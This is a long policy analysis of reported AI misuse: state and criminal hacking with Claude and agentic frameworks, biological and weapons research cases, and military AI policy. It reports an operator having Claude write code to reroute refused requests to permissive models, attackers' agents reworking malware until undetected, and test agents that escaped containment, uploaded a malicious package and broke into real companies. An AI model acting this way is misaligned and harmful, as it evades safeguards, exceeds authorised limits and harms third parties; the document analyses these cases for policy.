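Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group had a Russian-speaking member and matched public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Its AI agents also checked whether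 security products recognized its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognize their tools, which forces the attackers to build new ones, but AI reduces the time and money this takes.

Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to a collective called ShinyHunters used Claude to steal data for extortion. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

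All of these attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, the stronger models whose abilities alarmed US officials. This may be because the safeguards and restricted access worked, or because the attackers didn't need stronger models. A rule that applied only to models as capable as Mythos would not have covered the models used in these attacks.

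OpenAI and Microsoft have also warned of states using AI to automate hacking tasks, from writing code to running entire campaigns, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank. Google's threat researchers, quoted in PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used*, saw "productivity gains" in late 2025 among attackers who used AI to study targets, deceive people and write malware.

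### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). But on November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

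Many of these attacks relied on what officials call agentic offensive frameworks. A person gives the software a goal, and it uses an AI model to divide the goal into steps, carry them out, read the results and choose the next step. It can attack many organizations at once. The best-known framework, ARTEX, appeared in July 2026 as a free tool for testing one's own defences, and attackers adopted it within weeks.

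The table compares the 2025 Claude campaign with three campaigns that used ARTEX. The ARTEX figures come from The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) and a November 13 FBI alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

| Campaign | Known targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude, 2025 | About 30 organizations | "A handful" of break-ins |
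| China-aligned group, through the software supplier ConnectWise | Attempted logins at more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems | High-level access in at least several cases, sometimes within three hours |
| China-based group Vapor Panda, October 2026 | More than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries | Malware planted at nine |
| Criminals attacking South Korean financial institutions | Number not published | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen |

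The developer of ARTEX removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but this had little effect because people already had copies. By November 24, a count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet had reached 8,427, and 90% of them had first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and hired testers, so the count measures how widely the tool spread, not how many people used it in attacks.

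US agencies confirmed that AI-enabled cyberattacks had reached the United States. CISA's November 30 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), refers to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that campaigns since at least October had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. It described a broader shift towards "largely automated" attacks. In the campaigns investigators have documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks.

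Neither agency gave enough detail for an outsider to judge the scale of the attacks. The CISA alert doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had hit (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The FBI identified no victims or suspects and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Greig mentions incidents reported that autumn at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, among others, but these may not have involved AI. Officials blamed technical problems for most of the autumn's widely reported outages, which affected the NSA among others (Skinner, 2026).

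These officials proposed defensive measures. CISA asked organizations to fix flaws promptly, keep fewer systems on the internet, strengthen logins and rehearse their response to an attack. On December 1, FBI Director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, a six-step programme meant to help organizations prepare, respond faster and report break-ins (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). CISA did not mention any rule for AI developers in its alert.

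The autumn attacks are better evidence for account checks than for pre-deployment testing. The NCSC found that the attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Testing the best closed models before release would not stop attackers from using a Chinese open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A rule requiring American developers to check who is buying access, directly or through a reseller, could at least make illegal resale harder.

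### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC wrote that the weaknesses attackers exploited in the autumn weren't "new or novel", and that the frameworks gave them no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Only the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks also generate a lot of activity on a network, which makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. CISA likewise found that the frameworks don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit.

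Some officials have made the danger sound newer. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos and similar models "cyber weapons." According to a summary by the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, that month's Five Eyes statement warned that models capable of devastating new attacks were months away. In September, Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told CyberScoop that AI was "taking actors to the next level" and that the attacks hadn't yet peaked.

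The two views are largely compatible. Michael was talking about models that can find unknown flaws and build working attacks from them, whereas the attackers in the autumn mostly used weaker models to exploit familiar weaknesses. The Five Eyes agencies were right that change would come within months, but the public record doesn't yet include a devastating attack of a new kind, though one could still come. On December 1 the NCSC described new test results as "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, in which the designers had planted no flaw. Officials who cite the NCSC's November finding to dismiss the danger should also take these results into account.

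A familiar kind of attack can do more harm if it takes less work to carry out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group without AI attacks 20 organizations a month and gets into two of them, a success rate of 10%. With AI agents, it attacks 200 and gets into nine, even though its success rate falls to 4.5%. Vapor Panda's known success rate was about that low.

AI may also let less skilled people carry out familiar attacks. The FBI said in its November alert that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets, and Anthropic thinks that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Officials also claim that AI lowers the skill needed to use weapons in general, and the claim is plausible for hacking. But the named groups that used ARTEX are linked to China and were probably competent already. A better example, from Anthropic,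 is a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to its models to sustain a campaign against several victims. The company believes this would have taken many skilled people a year earlier, though that is an expert judgement made without a comparison group.

Counting attacks more carefully would only partly solve this problem. In its figures on online crime, the FBI attributes $632 million of $8.6 billion in investment-scam losses to AI-assisted fraud, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI thinks the AI figure may be an undercount. But even a complete count would show only that the criminals used AI. To measure uplift, investigators would also need to know how much the same criminals would have stolen without it.

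### Five cases of worrying biological research

To Anthropic's knowledge, its September report was the first in which a company publicly shared evidence that people might be misusing the company's products to develop biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, along with most technical details. In every case, the users hid their locations because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their countries.

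The most worrying case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work could help develop a vaccine, but it could also produce a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

Anthropic found that the request had come from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator was back within days. The operator then set up the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator had described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.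 The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, including mutations associated with airborne spread. Bird flu kills about half of the people with confirmed infections, and people have almost no immunity to it, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently between them. The plan was at an early stage, though the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models restricted the researcher to two weak ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design.

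The filters blocked little in the other three cases. A customer of another reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but knowing what the gene does could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The remaining two researchers studied venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes, largely with medical goals. One of them told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

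Nobody outside these projects knows whether any of them had a military purpose, or whether the experiments produced a more dangerous virus or toxin. It is also unclear what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm" and that the cases aren't evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude.

Others were less careful and presented the weapons purpose as established. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security research group, read the report before its release and told The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the findings were "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI. The Washington Examiner did the same in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*.

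The suspicion rests largely on the kind of research, the institutions and the secrecy. The secrecy is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a scientist with an innocent project has to hide to use Claude from a country where Anthropic bans it. Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But an innocent explanation from the scientists wouldn't rule out a weapons purpose. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

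The users in these cases were working scientists, some with access to advanced laboratories, so the cases don't support the officials' most common argument, that AI lets novices make weapons. They fit better with the worry that AI will speed up state programmes or help trained people. They also show a limit of voluntary safeguards, since users refused by one company can go to another. A common standard for American developers would reduce that problem, but foreign open-weight models would still be available.

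Anthropic's remedy is to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked, and to keep enough records to notice misuse. Gonzalez (2026) writes in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* that the report added to calls in Washington to halt the rapid advance of American AI. Members of Congress were reacting to several alarms that week. 정 attributes the Senate's faster work on a bill to the warnings from Anthropic's current and former staff. Gold reported that Young warned of attacks on infrastructure in a letter two weeks later.

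### Missiles, drones and other conventional weapons

The same Anthropic report has stronger evidence of work on conventional weapons, which officials discuss less. It describes six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, and in most of them the military purpose is hard to doubt.

A group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and planned a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers, with one writing guidance code and another reviewing it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group spread the work over many sessions and hid the software's purpose. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and asked Claude why within hours. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon, but by the time Anthropic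 banned it, the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

A small team of freelancers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. They designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision, which would make them autonomous weapons. The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic doesn't think the team was part of the Russian state and couldn't verify the team's claims of government funding.

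A Chinese user with links to military research institutions had Claude help build software that ranks an enemy's radars and air defences as targets. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another Chinese user drafted specifications and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. The other two cases involved buying restricted goods for Russian customers and gathering public information about American microwave weapons.

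The developers in these cases already had relevant expertise and, where they needed it, hardware. Claude saved them engineering time, which could matter a great deal to a small group that can't hire enough programmers, but much less to the Chinese military. Anthropic has since added filters for explosives and weapons development. A filter can block a question about a warhead, but rocket guidance software has a lot in common with civilian drone software, so checking users may again be more useful than checking their questions.

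### What a company can see and chooses to publish

A developer can see only what happens on its own service, and sometimes only part of that. The Chinese user who worked on air defences also ran a separate model on a private network that Anthropic couldn't monitor. The chikungunya platform used a service that doesn't retain the content of conversations. Someone who does all the work on a downloaded model would never appear in a company's report, so the published cases may overrepresent people who prefer American models or are careless about hiding their activity.

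Anthropic also chose the cases, which it describes as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical. They show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not how often. One report includes five biological cases and the previous ones include none, which could mean that misuse is growing, that Anthropic is looking harder, or that it has become more willing to publish.

Anthropic had reasons both to publish the report and to withhold it. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that the report appeared while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of the company's researchers announced his resignation over the industry's conduct. Frightening cases can make a model look powerful and its maker vigilant. Anthropic also recommends remedies, such as identity checks and record-keeping, that a company with a closed model can adopt but the publisher of an open-weight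 model can't enforce. Part of the report concerns Chinese laboratories that copy Claude by distillation, a practice that harms Anthropic itself. A Google threat report also described attempts to copy Google's models.

None of this is a good reason to disbelieve the cases. Several are embarrassing for Anthropic, especially the one in which an operator returned within days and had Claude write code to get around its own refusals. The Russian espionage case also has some outside support, because Microsoft had described the same method of stealing data in July. The biological cases are harder to check because Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, which was reasonable since they may be innocent. Still, officials who want to base a law on these cases should examine the underlying records instead of relying on a company's summary.

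### AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository that other people download software from. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. OpenAI's agent left its test environment and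 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

These incidents are evidence of weak containment, though officials sometimes mention them together with attacks by criminals and spies. Nobody at the developers chose the victims or wanted to harm them. The testers had asked the models to hack in what they thought was a closed environment, but the barrier between it and the internet failed, and the models carried on when they should have stopped. Account checks and filters for malicious users wouldn't have helped, because the users were the developers' own testers or people working with them.

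The incidents provide some evidence of the agents' capability. The agents got into real companies without anyone planning it, while the models in government tests took over simulated networks. But the agents used basic methods, which suggests that the companies' defences had ordinary gaps, and nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many tests ran.

Hawley demanded records about the Hugging Face break-in that could show whether OpenAI had isolated its agent properly. In their August letter, the five senators focused instead on the American models' refusals, which had hindered the victim's investigation. Hawley's approach addresses the cause of the break-in more directly. A law requiring more testing before release would also give agents more chances to escape, unless it set standards for isolating the tests and made developers report failures quickly.

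## Intelligence assessments and AI in armed forces

American intelligence agencies publish judgements about what rival states are doing with AI, and officials cite them in policy debates. Most of these judgements are about China's armed forces and China's ambition to lead the world in AI. They give little support to the claim that AI helps amateurs build weapons, and officials have mostly used them to argue that the American military should adopt AI faster.

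### The threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

Each year the director of national intelligence gives Congress an unclassified assessment of threats to the country. In the 2025 edition, analysts wrote that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the "most influential AI power by 2030". They thought China's military probably planned to use language models to spread fake news and imitate people online. They also described Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones.

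AI is much more prominent in the 2026 edition, released on March 18. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the edition as calling AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". The analysts said that armed forces had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and warned that engineers need to reduce the dangers of autonomy before anyone deploys it widely.

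Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented the assessment to the Senate. In a written statement, Gabbard (2026) called it critical that "humans remain in control" of how people use AI and of machines that might act against Americans' interests. The statement also mentioned AI's potential to help design weapons, but named no weapon and no country that had used AI in this way. It discussed terrorists and the growth of chemical and biological warfare capabilities without connecting either to AI. The 2024 edition of the assessment did raise the possibility that AI could help develop new chemical weapons, but in connection with the Chinese and Russian militaries rather than amateurs.

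Gabbard gave one example of an attack, in which hackers used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Her description closely matches a case Anthropic reported that month, in which a criminal used Claude against at least 17 organizations. If it is the same case, the most specific evidence about AI in her statement came from a company rather than from spying.

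The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's treatment of technology but criticized it for hedging on the most pressing threats, including hostile cyber operations already under way. Defense One noted that the assessment barely mentioned election interference and disinformation, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024. The Trump administration had meanwhile dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation, so a danger's absence from the assessment is weak evidence that analysts consider it small.

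### The Pentagon's report on China

The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, mostly describes 2024. Officials wrote that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). They also wrote that militaries could use such models to write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor propaganda. China's armed forces can obtain commercial advances through "military-civil fusion", a policy that directs companies and universities to support military research.

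In the preface to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), excerpted in Small Wars Journal, the Department of Defense wrote that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI. The department is much less alarming in the detailed chapter, where it describes the AI features on display at China's 2024 Zhuhai air show as either aspirational or modest. The exhibits included a model of a two-seat fighter meant to control accompanying drones. Unmanned systems that manufacturers advertised as using AI generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

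The same chapter describes China's shortage of advanced chips and its efforts to get around it. Huawei, for instance, used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Officials can cite the report as good evidence that China is trying hard to build military AI, but it is poor evidence that China already had advanced autonomous weapons. By late 2026, the report's information was also about two years old.

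The Pentagon's most confident claim about China's use of AI is that an online influence operation linked to China's Ministry of Public Security almost certainly spread content that included AI-generated material.

### How a judgement differs from a measurement

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind American models came from tests, and another laboratory could repeat at least the public tests. An intelligence judgement, by contrast, is an inference from incomplete evidence, such as intercepted messages, satellite images, agents' reports and public documents. Analysts decide how far to trust each item and what best explains the evidence as a whole. Outsiders usually cannot see the evidence, so they cannot check the reasoning.

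Under the agencies' analytic rules, "likely" and "probably" mean a chance of 55% to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst who has watched a missile fail in half of its many tests could be highly confident that the next test has an even chance of success. Gabbard's written statement gives no confidence levels for its claims about AI.

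| Claim | Stated likelihood | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| China has a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 (2025 assessment) | Almost certain | China published a plan in 2017 to lead in AI by 2030 |
| China's military plans to use language models for deception (2025 assessment) | Probable | No source given |
| Commercial AI will help China's military in cyberspace (Pentagon report) | Probable | State-linked hackers had used AI to study networks and deceive people |
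| AI will accelerate cyber threats (Gabbard, 2026) | Likely | One extortion case |
| Armed forces have used AI to influence targeting (Gabbard, 2026) | Stated as fact | Several accounts, including American ones |
| AI could aid weapons design (Gabbard, 2026) | None, only "potential" | No example given |

The percentages make some of these claims look more precise than they are. Gabbard did not say when cyber threats would increase or by how much, so almost any increase would fit her forecast, including the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

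Confident judgements can also be wrong. In October 2002 the agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended them years earlier. Still, no test of a model can answer some questions, such as whether a government intends to build a weapon or has a secret programme. For those, the judgement of people with access to secret evidence may be the best guide available. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told the House committee that the briefing gave the agencies' assessments and not personal opinions.

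### Finding targets, guiding drones and advising commanders

Military AI includes very different systems, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a single word for them. Three uses come up most often in debates about weapons.

Target-selection software analyses images from drones and satellites. Developers train a model on pictures in which people have labelled objects such as tanks or launchers. The model searches new pictures and gives each object a score for how closely it resembles a target. Other software combines the results with radar or intercepted signals and puts them on a map, which an officer uses to decide whether to attack. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known system of this kind, has greatly reduced the time needed to identify and strike targets, according to military leaders cited by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

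Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone films 10,000 vehicles and 100 of them are missile launchers. The software flags 95 of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 vehicles (198). It has classified about 98% of the vehicles correctly, but two-thirds of the 293 it flagged are not launchers. An officer may catch most of these errors by examining each flagged vehicle carefully, but probably won't if they approve each one within seconds.

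Drone guidance often only has to keep a drone on target after it loses its radio link. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and an enemy jammer can cut the link just before impact. If the drone carries a small computer, the pilot can mark a target while the link still works, and the computer then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it. A person still chooses the target, whereas in a fully autonomous attack the drone would search an area and choose for itself, perhaps by looking for anything that resembles a tank. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, expects US forces to need systems that can keep tracking targets after losing contact with their operators. It also warns that the technology has moved ahead of the testing, training and legal authorities that troops need in order to trust it.

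Decision support is the broadest of the three. The software may summarize reports, estimate where an enemy unit is going or suggest which aircraft should attack which target. It does not fire weapons, but it can affect many more attacks than a single autonomous drone can. A commander under pressure may have little time to question its output.

### What is known from recent wars

The best evidence of military AI use concerns tools that help people choose targets. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who was commanding US forces in the war with Iran, confirmed that they were using AI tools to sift data, but said that people made the final decisions about what to shoot.

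In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during Israel's war in Gaza. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, a person approved each strike but had little chance to notice a mistake.

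In Ukraine, computer guidance has helped drones get through jamming. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that it could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are approximate wartime figures rather than results from a controlled trial, but they explain why both armies want the technology. The second issue of the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at the US military academy at West Point, treats drone-dominated battlefields as something that already exists.

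Evidence that machines have chosen human targets on their own is much weaker. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person without that link. Outside investigators would find this difficult to prove because a drone's wreckage may look the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

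### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every shot, so a commander might exercise enough judgement by deciding where to release a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target.

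The 2023 version requires realistic tests, including against an enemy trying to interfere with the weapon. Designers have to limit how long and over what area it operates, and it must stop or prompt its operator for instructions if it cannot keep within those limits. Operators need training, and lawyers have to review the weapon. Senior Pentagon officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them.

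Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected don't need this senior approval. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, because a human can't always react quickly enough to a volley of missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

The drone whose pilot marks a target before the link fails would therefore usually not need senior review, but one that searches for its own targets normally would. Software that only proposes targets is not a weapon and largely falls outside the directive, which is a weakness if the main danger is a tired officer approving bad suggestions.

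### A reason to adopt AI faster

Officials have seldom used China's military AI as an argument for restricting the technology. *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that competition with China shaped defence policy under both Biden and Trump. It argues that Biden's domestic approach put regulation ahead of integration and that policy has since shifted rapidly.

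In December 2025, the month the China report appeared, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give millions of its personnel commercial AI. It started with a version of Google's Gemini, and officials soon announced that xAI's models would follow. By October 2026, one of the organizations behind Maven had the mission of creating an "SI-First" military, according to the trade site Soldier Systems (2026). ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.) The Naval Academy was setting up a school to teach the subject alongside robotics and autonomous systems.

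Adopting AI faster is a reasonable response if a rival's AI would give it an advantage in battle, because limiting American autonomous weapons would not remove China's. But that doesn't justify fielding an unreliable weapon, which could kill the wrong people or give an enemy something to exploit. The *Modern War Journal*, which favours military innovation, made a similar point: "Technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability."

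When officials do seek restrictions, they usually aim them at the rival. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. An unusual June 2026 proposal, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the Pentagon plan how to limit the spread of "artificial general intelligence and other highly advanced" systems. The planners would define which capabilities were dangerous enough to control. The proposal treats advanced AI somewhat like nuclear technology, which the American military uses but tries to keep from others.

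### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens from the American military's use of AI, while the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits in a statement on February 26. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected to them mainly on practical grounds, arguing that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's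 life.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Officials also worried that a supplier might object to an operation and withdraw software that troops were relying on.

The Pentagon is right that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should decide how the country fights. But a promise to act lawfully gives limited reassurance when few laws deal with autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A company is also entitled to decline a contract. The government could have ended the negotiations and bought from a competitor, and by May it had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks. Declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" went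 much further, because Congress created that power mainly to keep out suppliers an adversary might use for sabotage or spying.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action and Trump's instruction to agencies to stop using Claude. She found that the government had probably retaliated illegally against the company for its public criticism. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under another law while it considered the case. In September Klare reported that the dispute was still in federal court, that many agencies were using Claude in some capacity and that a friendly settlement was possible. The rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier and didn't decide whether the military may use autonomous weapons.

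### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump's national security memorandum of early June addressed several issues from the dispute. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the memorandum directs agencies to prevent anyone from acting without prior approval to "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on. It also directs them to use models from several suppliers, so that losing one would matter less.

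The rule on modifications has a sensible purpose, since an unexpected update could change how a tested system behaves during an operation. But the rule could also delay repairs, because a developer that discovers its model misreads certain images may need the government's permission before correcting the fault.

The memorandum also requires that systems in use be robust and controllable, and that commanders remain accountable for them. Klare quotes it as prohibiting the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against Americans. This covers less than Anthropic had asked for, because Amodei was also concerned about surveillance that current law allows.

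In a memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09 and told national security agencies to review important guidance every year. The new directive could strengthen the existing tests or relax them. The memorandum replaced one that Biden signed in October 2024, which the White House said had burdened the military's adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

### What Trump and Xi agreed

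On November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had reached an understanding in Shenzhen on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing it in different ways. He first said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

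The version that requires a human in every military decision would stop a drone from choosing its own target, but the version that requires one only for launching a major operation would let a general order an invasion and leave thousands of drones to choose targets within it. The narrower version would probably require no change to Directive 3000.09, under which a person already decides to activate a weapon. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

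Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but clearer understanding in Lima in November 2024. In the White House's account, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudent and responsible development of military AI. The nuclear commitment covers one decision that both governments already had strong reasons to leave to humans. The 2026 understanding might cover far more, depending on which of Bessent's descriptions is accurate.

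Neither understanding is a treaty or provides for inspections. Inspecting autonomous weapons would be hard in any case, because a software update could turn a drone that waits for permission into one that doesn't. A shared statement can still be useful because it gives officers in both countries a standard to cite and could be a starting point for more detailed talks.

The limits differ in whom they bind and in how easily someone can change them.

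| Limit | Who has to follow it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | The Pentagon's leaders |
| June 2026 memorandum | National security agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | The president |
| Use limits in a supplier's contract | The company and the agency that signed | Both parties, by agreement |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nobody, as a matter of law | Either government |
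| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Nobody, as a matter of law | Either government |

Bessent denied that competition over AI would affect the understanding with China. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### Jay Clayton's task force

Trump asked the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as director of national intelligence, to review AI policy as a whole. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, are also members. The Associated Press also lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel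 office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is supposed to consult companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

Its main task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Counting from the October 4 announcement, the report is due by February 1, 2027. There was no sign of a published report by early December.

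Clayton now has two roles that can conflict. A director of national intelligence is supposed to tell the president what the evidence shows, whether or not it suits the administration's policy. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the new post puts Clayton in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The arrangement could bring secret evidence about foreign threats into those discussions sooner. It could also make the next threat assessment harder to trust on AI, because the official who presents it will have helped write the policy it might support or undermine.

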